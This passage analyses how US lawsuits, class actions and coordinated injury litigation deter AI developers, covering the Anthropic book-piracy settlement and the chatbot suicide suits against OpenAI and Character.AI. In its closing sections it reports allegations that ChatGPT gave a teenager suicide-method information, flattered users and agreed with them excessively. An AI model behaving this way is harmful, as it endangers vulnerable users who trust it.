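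OpenAI has also sought evidence from its critics. While defending a lawsuit by Musk in 2025, it sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profit groups, according to NBC News. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, including from people outside the case. One went to Encode, a three-person group that had campaigned for California's AI safety law, SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home and served him with a subpoena for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

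Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so it was reasonable to ask who was funding the group and whether it was working with Musk. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Kwon's explanation fits Encode better than the Midas Project, a small watchdog that also received a subpoena but had taken no part in Musk's case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers then refused to cover the organisation. A recipient can ask a court to narrow a subpoena, but a tiny organisation may have to spend a good part of its budget on a lawyer to do so.

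### Lawyers and investors who share the risk

Most injured Americans who sue hire a lawyer on a contingency fee. The lawyer covers the costs of the lawsuit, usually takes a third of any award, and gets nothing if the client loses. Specialist firms also handle many similar cases, so they know the experts and judges and can reuse evidence from one client's case in the next.

In the contest model, a contingency fee spares the client from funding the case but makes the stakes less equal, because the lawyer pays all the costs and keeps only a third of the award. In a $5 million claim, she has about $1.7 million at stake against the developer's $5 million, so she spends about $310,000 and wins 25 percent of the time. The client does better than with $100,000 of its own money, but worse than if it could pay for the best possible case.

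Against a developer with $50 million at stake, the lawyer would win only 3 percent of the time and make an average profit of less than $2,000, so she would probably turn the case down. With all ten victims as clients, she would win 25 percent of the time and make about $1 million on average. Law firms that advertise for people with a particular injury are trying to gather clients in this way.

Litigation funders use investors' money to pay some or all of a plaintiff's legal costs in return for part of the award, and lose their investment if the plaintiff loses. Funders of American commercial lawsuits managed about $16 billion in 2024, according to Westfleet Advisors, a consultancy. They often look for expected damages of around ten times their investment, which rules out most individual claims. A case that needs $4 million of funding, for example, would have to be worth about $40 million.

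Litigation funders can also disagree with the plaintiffs they fund. Burford Capital, one of the largest funders, went to arbitration to stop the food distributor Sysco from settling price-fixing claims for less than Burford thought they were worth.

A backer who does not care about profit can fund much smaller claims. Peter Thiel, a technology investor whom the website Gawker had outed as gay, spent about $10 million supporting lawsuits against its publisher. One was the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy claim, which won $140 million from a Florida jury in 2016 and drove the publisher into bankruptcy. OpenAI said it issued its subpoenas because it suspected Musk might be secretly supporting its critics similarly. Large AI developers have many wealthy enemies, so some plaintiffs will find such a backer. But backers motivated by grudges won't reliably fund the cases about the harms that most need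 preventing.

### When the plaintiff is rich

Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI despite his wealth. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused Sam Altman, its chief executive, of turning a charity into a business behind his back (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). He sought an order forcing OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI argued that it needed outside capital to build advanced AI and that Musk had himself supported commercial structures (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

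The jury never decided who was right about that, because it found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. It reached that finding in May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and no more than about two hours of deliberation, as Fortune (2026) reports. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and said there was substantial evidence for it. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal.

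The case shows that money cannot save a claim filed too late, and that a court can end an enormous dispute on a narrow point. It is a poor test of whether wealth helps against a weaker opponent, because OpenAI could also afford as many lawyers as it wanted. Ordinary victims are likely to miss filing deadlines more often than billionaires, who usually have lawyers keeping track of the dates.

Apple has had more success so far. It sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that the company had used former Apple employees to obtain secret information. By October a judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster timetable and called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. Any plaintiff can request such an order, but Apple had the staff to find out early what evidence might be missing and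 the lawyers to raise the issue at once.

Two older cases show what happens when a richer plaintiff sues a small technology company. Veoh was a video-sharing site with about $70 million from investors including Michael Eisner, the former head of Disney. Universal Music sued it in 2007 over copyrighted music in videos that users had uploaded, and also sued several of its investors. Veoh won in the trial court in 2009, because copyright law protects sites that remove infringing material when they learn of it. It went bankrupt in February 2010, and its founder blamed the weak economy and the distraction of the legal battles. An appeals court later upheld Veoh's victory, but the business was already gone. The courts did not make Universal pay Veoh's lawyers' fees.

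Ross Intelligence was a start-up that used AI to search legal documents. In 2020 Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued Ross, accusing it of copying Westlaw's material to train its system. Ross announced within months that it would close, saying the lawsuit had prevented it from raising money or finding a buyer. A judge did not decide the main question until 2025, ruling largely in favour of Thomson Reuters, and an appeals court agreed to review that ruling.

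The courts ruled differently in the two cases, at least at first, but both companies had gone out of business before the litigation ended. For a small company, the cost of a lawsuit can matter more than whether it broke the law, so litigation can deter lawful products along with harmful ones. Google or Anthropic can pay its lawyers for as long as an appeal takes. The same lawsuit could therefore drive a small developer out of the market while barely changing how a large one behaves.

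## Class actions

A class action is a single lawsuit that a few named plaintiffs bring on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim. The outcome binds the whole class, except people who opt out. Victims can therefore pool their claims without first finding one another or agreeing to share the costs. In the contest model, pooling raised the plaintiffs' chance of winning from 9 to 50 percent.

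### Why small claims become worth bringing

In the earlier example of a flaw that costs half a million people $200 each, no lawyer would take one person's claim. A lawyer who represented the whole class and won the full $100 million might earn $25 million, because the federal appeals court for the western states treats 25 percent of the money recovered as the normal fee.

A class action also makes it more likely that the developer will have to pay. In the earlier $100 million example, the chance of paying was 10 percent, partly because half of the victims who traced the harm to a model did not sue. A class action covering all of them would raise the chance to 20 percent. The class can also include people who never noticed their loss, as long as the lawyers can identify them.

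Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal courts. Plaintiffs who want money usually have to meet six requirements, which are explained in the Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024).

| Requirement | What the plaintiffs must show |
|---|---|
| Numerosity | There are too many victims to join one lawsuit individually (more than about 40 is usually enough) |
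| Commonality | All the claims share at least one central question |
| Typicality | The named plaintiffs' claims are like everyone else's |
| Adequacy | The named plaintiffs and their lawyers are competent and have no serious conflict with the rest of the class |
| Predominance | The shared questions outweigh the questions that differ from person to person |
| Superiority | A class action is better than the alternatives, such as separate lawsuits |

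The case then goes through several stages:

1. The plaintiffs ask the judge to certify the class, which means allowing the case to proceed for everyone. The losing side can ask an appeals court to review the decision immediately, but the appeals court may refuse.
2. The plaintiffs' lawyers notify the members, who can opt out and keep the right to sue alone.
3. The two sides go to trial or, much more often, settle.
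4. The judge hears objections to a settlement and approves it only if it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate".
5. An administrator collects claims and pays the members.

### Seven million pirated books

The largest class action against an AI developer so far is Bartz v. Anthropic, filed in August 2024 by the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction authors, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books in 2021 and 2022 from three pirate collections, Books3, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog".

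For legal reasons, Anthropic later became less keen to train on pirated books. In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project. His team bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic also kept the pirated copies.

Anthropic's defence was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup gave a different answer for each kind of copying:

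- Training language models on the books was fair use, because it was "exceedingly transformative".
- Scanning the books Anthropic had bought was fair use, because the company had only swapped a paper copy for a digital one.
- Building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not fair use.

The authors had not claimed that Claude reproduced their books for users, so Alsup did not rule on that.

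### How Alsup defined the class

At this point Anthropic could not lose much money. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each work that a company wilfully copies. Anthropic had pirated six books by the three authors, so it could owe them at most $900,000.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (17 July 2025), Alsup certified a class of people who owned rights in books from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic had argued that nobody could reliably work out which books it had copied or who owned them. But the co-founder who downloaded Library Genesis also downloaded a catalogue listing each book's title, author, publisher and identification number. Anthropic's own expert would not say that the catalogue's error rate exceeded 1 percent.

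The authors also asked for a class covering the 196,640 files in Books3. Alsup refused because there was no practical way to identify the books: the collection had no catalogue, and some files had names like "math". Anthropic therefore avoided a class claim over Books3 because of the pirates' poor records. Many people harmed by AI will be similarly hard to identify. For example, nobody keeps a list of the people who received bad tax advice from a chatbot.

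Anthropic's lawyers said a class action was unnecessary because Congress had designed statutory damages to make each copyright owner's case worth bringing, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*. Judge Alsup thought few owners could match Anthropic's resources, and that without a class there would probably be no lawsuit. If courts refused to certify classes in cases like this, he wrote, "as the scope of copying grows, so does the impunity".

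In June 2025 another judge in the same court ruled for Meta, finding that its training on books, many of which it had also taken from pirate libraries, was fair use on the evidence before him. No class had been certified, so the decision bound only the 13 authors who had sued.

### Why Anthropic settled

At the time, Anthropic's lawyers estimated that the class might cover five million books, which at $150,000 each would come to $750 billion. The final list had 482,460 books. The table compares the possible awards for that list with the $60 billion valuation of Anthropic used in Trout's test.

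| Award per book | Total | Share of $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $200, the minimum if Anthropic reasonably believed the copying was lawful | $0.10 billion | 0.2% |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $0.36 billion | 0.6% |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion | 2.5% |
| $30,000, the maximum without wilfulness | $14.5 billion | 24% |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful copying | $72.4 billion | 121% |

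A jury could have chosen almost any of these figures. Even a 2 percent chance of the maximum would have had an expected cost of about $1.4 billion, nearly as much as the settlement. Appealing would not have removed the danger, because a losing defendant normally has to post security to stop the plaintiffs from collecting during the appeal, and Anthropic would have struggled to do that for tens of billions of dollars.

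Anthropic asked the federal appeals court to overturn the certification, arguing that it put "inordinate pressure" on the company to settle whatever the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). Authors Alliance (2025), an authors' group that favours wide access to books, agreed and told the court that a forced settlement would leave important questions about AI and copyright unanswered. Anthropic agreed to settle in August, before the appeals court had acted and four months before the scheduled trial.

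Alsup had already found that Anthropic had no fair use defence for its pirated library, and the main question left for the jury was how much the company should pay. Critics often say that class actions force companies to pay for weak claims, but that doesn't fit this case well. Authors Alliance was right about the legal questions, though. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) points out that because of the deal, no appeals court will review Alsup's rulings, and other judges are free to disagree with them.

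A trial was risky for the authors too. They could have lost on appeal, and a court might have cut an award of many billions as unconstitutionally large.

### Who received the money

Alsup did not approve the settlement at first. He worried that lawyers would force the deal "down the throat of authors", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* (2025). He gave preliminary approval on 25 September 2025, after the lawyers supplied more detail on how claims would work.

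Alsup has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the administrator reached owners of 99.5 percent of the books by post or email. Owners filed claims for 440,490 books, or 91.3 percent of the list, and valid opt-outs covered 1,802. The owners who opted out gave up about $5.6 million in total, but could win up to $270 million in their own lawsuits.

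Such a high claims rate is rare. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites some estimates that fewer than 10 percent of members file claims in an average class action. A low claims rate weakens deterrence only if the company gets the unclaimed money back. Anthropic does not, but a company that did would pay about $10 million plus fees on a $100 million settlement with a 10 percent claims rate.

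After fees and expenses, about $3,127 remains for each claimed book. Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force generally share it equally with their publisher, which many of them resent. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 books on the list, stands to receive about $21 million before deductions. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, were due to go out in the week of 23 November 2026. The rest cannot be paid until Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund, due in 2027.

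Most of the seven million pirated copies earned the copyright owners nothing, because many were duplicates and others were books that nobody had registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Owners of unregistered books can still sue, but they can't collect statutory damages, so they would have to prove an actual loss, which might be no more than the price of a book. Copyright owners who registered in time are still better off than most other people harmed by AI, who have no statute that sets damages for their loss.

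### Did the settlement deter anyone?

When the two sides agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement, it equaled about nine months of Anthropic's revenue at the roughly $2 billion a year that Trout used in his test. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every eight days. The settlement did not deter investors in 2025 either. They put in $13 billion, at a valuation of $183 billion, in the same week that the company announced the terms.

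The settlement is better compared with the cost of obeying the law. If Anthropic had pirated five million different books and could have bought and scanned them for $30 each, it would have saved $150 million, a tenth of what the settlement cost. A developer facing the same choice today should therefore buy the books if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of having to pay a similar settlement.

But Anthropic paid about five years after the downloads. For a company that could earn 20 percent a year on its money, paying $1.5 billion five years later is equivalent to paying about $600 million at the time of the download. At that cost, piracy is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 25 percent. This calculation also leaves out the time saved by not buying and scanning millions of books. If piracy let a start-up release a competitive model several months earlier, that could be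 worth far more than $600 million.

The settlement required few changes at Anthropic. The company must destroy the pirated files and the copies it made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It keeps its models, and it told the court that it had not used the two pirate libraries to train any model it released commercially. Martínez-Olguín rejected class members' requests for licensing schemes, for Claude to credit its sources and for the deletion of models, because they went beyond the settlement. But class members gave up only claims over Anthropic's past copying. They can still sue over anything Claude writes and over any copying since 25 August 2025.

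Anthropic's most important change began six months before Bartz filed her complaint, when it hired the former Google manager to find a new way of getting books. In internal messages, its staff gave legal reasons for moving away from pirated books. The threat of liability therefore seems to have changed how the company obtained new books, but it took a lawsuit to make it give up the pirated ones it already had.

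The effect on other developers is harder to see because they keep their training data secret. Most of the copying that authors complain about happened years ago, and a company can't undo it by behaving better now. The clearest result so far is more lawsuits. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed Theranos, and several other writers sued Anthropic and five other AI companies in December 2025. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own suits against Anthropic. TechSpot reports that music publishers want $3 billion from the company over more than 20,000 songs and other works, roughly the $150,000 maximum for each.

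Some developers now pay for licences instead, but Alsup's ruling lets them buy one second-hand copy of a book and train on it, which is cheaper and earns the author nothing. The settlement makes piracy expensive but does little for writers whose main worry is competition from AI.

### Customers who have signed away the right

A developer can use its terms of service to stop customers from bringing a class action. AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011) began when AT&T charged Vincent and Liza Concepcion $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. Their contract required customers to bring claims individually in arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. California law treated many such class-action waivers as unfair and unenforceable. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule.

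OpenAI's American consumer terms contain an arbitration clause and a class waiver, which new users have 30 days to reject, though few are likely to. If a flaw in ChatGPT cost half a million users $200 each, nearly all of them would have to pursue their claims individually, and the company's expected liability would be close to zero. The waiver does not cover people who never accepted the terms, which is one reason copyright owners have been able to use class actions against AI developers more easily than the developers' customers can.

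Lawyers have partly got around these clauses by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, because companies usually have to pay most of the fees. In 2020 Judge Alsup ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, which would cost about $9.5 million in fees before anyone heard a case. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 demands. OpenAI's terms now group similar claims into batches, which reduces the fees and weakens this tactic.

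### People who were put at risk but not harmed

Statutory damages multiply quickly across a class, but in federal court every member who collects must have suffered a concrete injury. The leading case is TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. A jury awarded damages to all 8,185, but the Supreme Court ruled that the other 6,332 had no right to sue over the false label because TransUnion had never shown it to anyone.

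The ruling matters for AI because many safety failures put large numbers of people at risk but harm only a few. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves a million users' conversations open to the public, and strangers read a thousand of them. Federal courts might hear claims only over the thousand that were read. A company that expects to pay for one exposure in a thousand has little reason to prevent the exposure. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, so some of the other claims may survive there.

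### Injuries that differ from person to person

Class actions work badly for serious injuries. In Amchem Products v. Windsor (1997), 20 companies tried to settle present and future asbestos claims through a single class, which may have included millions of people. The Supreme Court rejected the class because members had worked with different products for different lengths of time, and some had cancer while others were still healthy. Sick members also needed generous payments immediately, while healthy members needed the money to last in case they fell ill later.

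Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide are hard to bring as class actions because the facts differ for each user. OpenAI's defence against Adam Raine's family, for example, depends on what Adam had written to ChatGPT and on his state of mind before he used it. A court might treat the chatbot's design as a shared question, but it would still have to decide separately whether the design caused each death. Families therefore generally have to bring their own cases, though courts can handle the cases together.

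### When the lawyers would rather settle

Class members rarely have enough money at stake to supervise their lawyers, and the lawyers may gain from a deal that is bad for the class. Suppose a company offers $100 million to settle, and the lawyers take 25 percent of whatever the class recovers. A trial would cost the lawyers another $25 million and have a 60 percent chance of winning $300 million. The lawyers would make $25 million by settling and an average of $20 million by going to trial, while the class would get $75 million from the settlement and an average of $135 million from a trial.

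| | Class members expect | Lawyers expect, after trial costs |
|---|---|---|
| Settle now | $75 million | $25 million |
| Go to trial | $135 million | $20 million |

The lawyers do better by settling, although class members would do much better on average at trial. The company also saves money, because it pays $100 million instead of an expected award of $180 million. Judges are supposed to reject such settlements, but neither side has any reason to point out the flaws in a deal it negotiated.

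In Bartz, Martínez-Olguín did examine the fees closely. The lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. She awarded them $101.6 million, or 3.75 times the value of their hours at normal rates. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) calculates this as about $2,953 an hour. Each of the three class representatives received $15,000.

Paying lawyers by the hour leaves more for the class but gives the lawyers less reason to hold out for a better offer. If another year of negotiation had doubled the fund to $3 billion, their fee would probably not have doubled. Writer Beware reports that other law firms have appealed because they were left out of the award, and that a class member has appealed over the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books.

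### A class that became a shareholder

A class action can produce a claim larger than the defendant can pay. When a limited fund cannot cover every claim, Rule 23 allows a class that members cannot opt out of, so that the first people to sue cannot take all the money. In Ortiz v. Fibreboard (1999), another asbestos case, the Supreme Court held that the two sides must prove the fund is limited and cannot just agree on a limit between themselves.

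Clearview AI copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. People in the photographs sued under several laws, including Illinois's biometric privacy act, which allows $1,000 for each careless violation and $5,000 for each reckless one. A million claims at $1,000 would come to $1 billion, but Clearview was worth only about $225 million and had little cash, so the plaintiffs accepted shares in the company instead.

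In March 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave the class a 23 percent stake in Clearview, valued at about $52 million. Members are paid if the company goes public, is sold or is liquidated. A court-appointed official can instead sell the stake or demand 17 percent of the company's revenue from the date of approval until September 2027.

The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the Clearview deal. It did not restrict the company's use of the photographs, although an earlier settlement had already stopped Clearview from selling the database to most private companies. Under the deal, the victims will also receive more money if the business they sued over does better.

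The settlement probably got the class more than a bankruptcy would have. But it is a weaker deterrent, because the owners kept 77 percent of a company that a full judgment would have wiped out. Paying in shares can still cost the owners of a fast-growing company much more than paying in cash. In September 2025, $1.5 billion was about 0.8 percent of Anthropic's value. At the company's present value of about $1.4 trillion, a 0.8 percent stake would be worth more than $11 billion, before accounting for dilution from shares issued since.

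## Coordinated injury lawsuits and test trials

Families who sue over a death or serious injury can rarely use a class action because the facts differ too much from case to case. They can still share most of the legal work, because American courts often assign similar injury suits to a single judge while each family keeps its own claim.

### One judge, many lawsuits

In federal multidistrict litigation, a panel of seven judges can move similar suits from anywhere in the country to one judge, who handles everything before trial, including the exchange of evidence. Each case is then supposed to return to its original court for trial, but only a few percent do, because most settle or end first. California's state courts have a similar process called a coordination proceeding.

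| | Class action | Federal multidistrict litigation | California coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every class member who does not opt out | People who sued in federal court | People who sued in California's state courts |
| Who can accept a settlement | The class representatives, with the judge's approval | Each plaintiff | Each plaintiff |
| What the one judge handles | The whole case | Everything before trial | Everything before trial, and the trials |
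| Effect of one trial on the other claims | Binds the class | Normally not binding | Normally not binding |

Coordinating lawsuits helps people who have not sued only if lower costs or publicity persuade them to file, so it does less for them than a class action does.

Coordinating injury lawsuits saves plaintiffs a great deal of money because their lawyers can question an executive once instead of hundreds of times. The judge usually appoints a small group of lawyers to do the shared work and makes the other plaintiffs' lawyers pay for it with a few percent of whatever their clients recover. This gives plaintiffs less reason to wait for someone else to pay for the first suit.

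### Using a few trials to price the rest

One judge cannot hold thousands of trials, so the two sides usually try a few cases, called bellwether trials, and use the results to negotiate over the others. In principle, the average claim is worth the plaintiffs' chance of winning multiplied by the average award when they win.

A few trials give only a rough estimate of plaintiffs' chance of winning. If plaintiffs won 10 of 16 randomly chosen trials, their true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 85 percent. The cases often aren't chosen at random, either. In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected a plan to decide key questions in about 3,000 claims against Chevron by trying 30 of them, with each side choosing 15. That sample would have contained the best and worst cases instead of typical ones.

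Settlements can pay far less per claim than jury verdicts, as in the lawsuits over 3M's military earplugs. Veterans who said the earplugs had failed to protect their hearing won 10 of 16 test trials, and juries awarded 13 plaintiffs about $265 million, or about $20 million each. In 2023 3M agreed to pay $6 billion to settle roughly 250,000 claims, or about $24,000 each. Many of those claims were weaker than the ones that went to trial, and 3M was appealing the verdicts. It had also put the subsidiary that made the earplugs into bankruptcy, but a judge dismissed the bankruptcy case shortly before the settlement.

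### The social media trials

Thousands of people have sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, alleging that social media harmed their mental health when they were children. One coordinated proceeding is in a Los Angeles state court and another in a federal court in Oakland.

The first Los Angeles test trial concerned a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial (Engadget's *Jury rules against Meta and YouTube in social media addiction case*). In March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, a majority of the jurors found against Meta and Google (Newsday 2026). They awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta owed 70 percent, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google (Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media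 addiction trial*). In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, and both companies are appealing (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

Meta takes in $4.2 million roughly every 11 minutes, so the verdict matters only for what it implies about the other claims. The table compares the total for a hypothetical 3,000 claims like K.G.M.'s with Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion.

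| What Meta pays on average per claim | Total | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $4.2 million, as in the verdict | $12.6 billion | 6% |
| $2.1 million, if it wins half the cases | $6.3 billion | 3% |
| $24,000, the average in the 3M settlement | $72 million | 0.04% |

The highest total is 175 times the lowest, and one verdict is weak evidence of which is closer to the truth. Rossini (2026) notes in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that the damages look modest until they are multiplied across thousands of claims. That is right, but plaintiffs with weak cases will not win as much as K.G.M. did. The punitive damages equal the compensatory damages. By the earlier formula, that ratio restores full deterrence only if a company expects to pay for half of the harm it causes.

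The next trials have been delayed. The second Los Angeles case was due in July 2026, but in August the plaintiffs' lawyer was still asking the judge to combine it with the third, while a lawyer for Meta called them "fundamentally different cases" (Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*). In September the two sides were arguing over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, which could give jurors another explanation for a teenager's depression (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). A court that struggles to combine two of these cases is unlikely to certify a class of thousands.

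### What a settlement keeps out of court

Hundreds of school districts have also sued the social media companies, mostly to recover what they have spent dealing with students' mental health problems. In May 2026 Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first of these cases to approach trial. The companies had chosen it as the first test case, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies. The next school district case, brought by Tucson's schools, is due for trial in January 2027.

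The Tech Oversight Project sees the settlement as a sign of how damaging the evidence was. That may be right, but companies can have other reasons to settle. If both sides had the same expectations, a trial would be as likely to lower the price of the remaining claims as to raise it by the same amount. A company gains by avoiding trial if it knows its documents look worse than the plaintiffs think, or if publicity would attract new plaintiffs. Publicity probably matters more here, because the plaintiffs' lawyers have already seen many of the internal documents but the public has not.

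Rossini makes a similar point about Meta's August settlement with state attorneys general, which ended a federal trial that had barely begun. Much of the evidence about Meta's research on young users will now stay out of public view. Future victims, legislators and other companies' safety staff could have used it.

Settlements also leave the law unclear. An appeals court's ruling can decide a legal question for similar cases in its jurisdiction, which a jury's verdict cannot do. The appeal in K.G.M.'s case may therefore matter more than the $6 million verdict, particularly if the court decides whether Section 230 protects design features such as endless scrolling.

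### Whether a chatbot is a product

The first major lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot ended in a settlement. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 following months of conversations with the company's chatbots. Character.AI argued that it provided a service, not a product, and so could not be liable for a product defect. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

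Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The judge ruled at an early stage, when courts assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the case settled in January 2026 before anyone had to prove them. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker, which could matter to any large developer whose technology runs inside another company's app.

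If ChatGPT is a product rather than a service, a family can sue under strict liability and does not need to show that OpenAI was careless. Under an unusual California rule, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This partly makes up for the company's advantage in information, because OpenAI would have to produce its own test results to defend the design.

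Courts have disagreed about whether social media is a product. In 2023 one California judge found Facebook more like a service, while the federal judge in Oakland decided to examine each feature separately. The Los Angeles judge rejected strict product liability but allowed negligence claims, and K.G.M. won on negligence. Families suing over ChatGPT could therefore win damages for negligence even if a court decides ChatGPT is not a product.

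### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about wanting to die. According to his parents, it gave him information about suicide methods, including the one he used (Los Angeles Times 2025). They are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn and unfair business practices. Their lawyers also say OpenAI rushed the model to market to make money (Arshad 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). If they prove this, the case would support Trout's view that competition leads developers to take too little care.

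The Raines also allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations and already used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If that is true, it would be consistent with the theory of deterrence, because copyright owners were already suing OpenAI under a statute that set damages for each work, while nobody had yet sued it over a suicide.

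In November 2025 two groups that specialise in suing technology companies, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits. Four concerned deaths, and three came from users who survived. The lawyers asked for coordination, arguing that all the cases involved the same version of the same product. They blame features such as ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to agree with users.

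OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son, a ChatGPT user. The Raines had the oldest suit and the most to lose from waiting for the others. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 cases as proceeding No. 5431 and paused them until a new judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The pause also gave OpenAI the delay it had separately requested. Coordination spreads the cost of a lawsuit, but it may delay a family with a strong, well-funded case.

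The proceeding had about two dozen suits by July, when plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December the proceeding, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, had 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The first trial does not appear to have a date, and Swift reports that the litigation could last for years.

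Most of the suits rely on strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Some add claims for invasion of privacy, manslaughter and encouraging suicide, as in three that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October. OpenAI has several defences:

- **Service:** ChatGPT is a service, so product liability does not apply.
- **Cause:** OpenAI says ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death.
- **Misuse:** Adam broke the terms of use, which forbid users from getting around safety measures.
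- **Foreseeability:** In a Florida suit over a 2025 university shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

The misuse defence looks weaker when a company could expect the misuse. A distressed teenager who says his questions are for a story would not surprise a safety team. The causation defence is stronger, because a jury would have to decide what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, which nobody can observe.

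Other suits are outside the proceeding. In September 2026, 30 people who were at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court, following suits by the families of seven other victims in April (Bond 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The April suits accuse OpenAI of failing to tell the police about the alleged shooter. Judge Richard Seeborg has refused to pause another federal suit while the California proceeding continues. He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI might have known about the risk of suicide but not the risk to other people (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

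No jury has yet valued any of these claims. If OpenAI had to pay the $6 million that K.G.M. won in each of the 33 coordinated suits, the total would be $198 million, less than two days' revenue at its current rate. Juries may award far more for a child's death, but even ten times as much would be about 18 days' revenue. The larger threat is the number of people who might sue later. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and state attorneys general are now suing OpenAI too.

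### Safety changes since the suits

AI companies have made several safety changes since families began to sue, but other pressures were growing at the same time.

| Date | Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much | Users complain publicly; no family has yet sued OpenAI over a suicide |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes its plans for helping users in distress | The Raines sue on the same day |
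| Late August 2025 | Meta says it will stop its chatbots from discussing self-harm with teenagers | Reuters has exposed Meta's internal chatbot rules, and a senator is investigating |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into chatbots, and the Senate holds a hearing |
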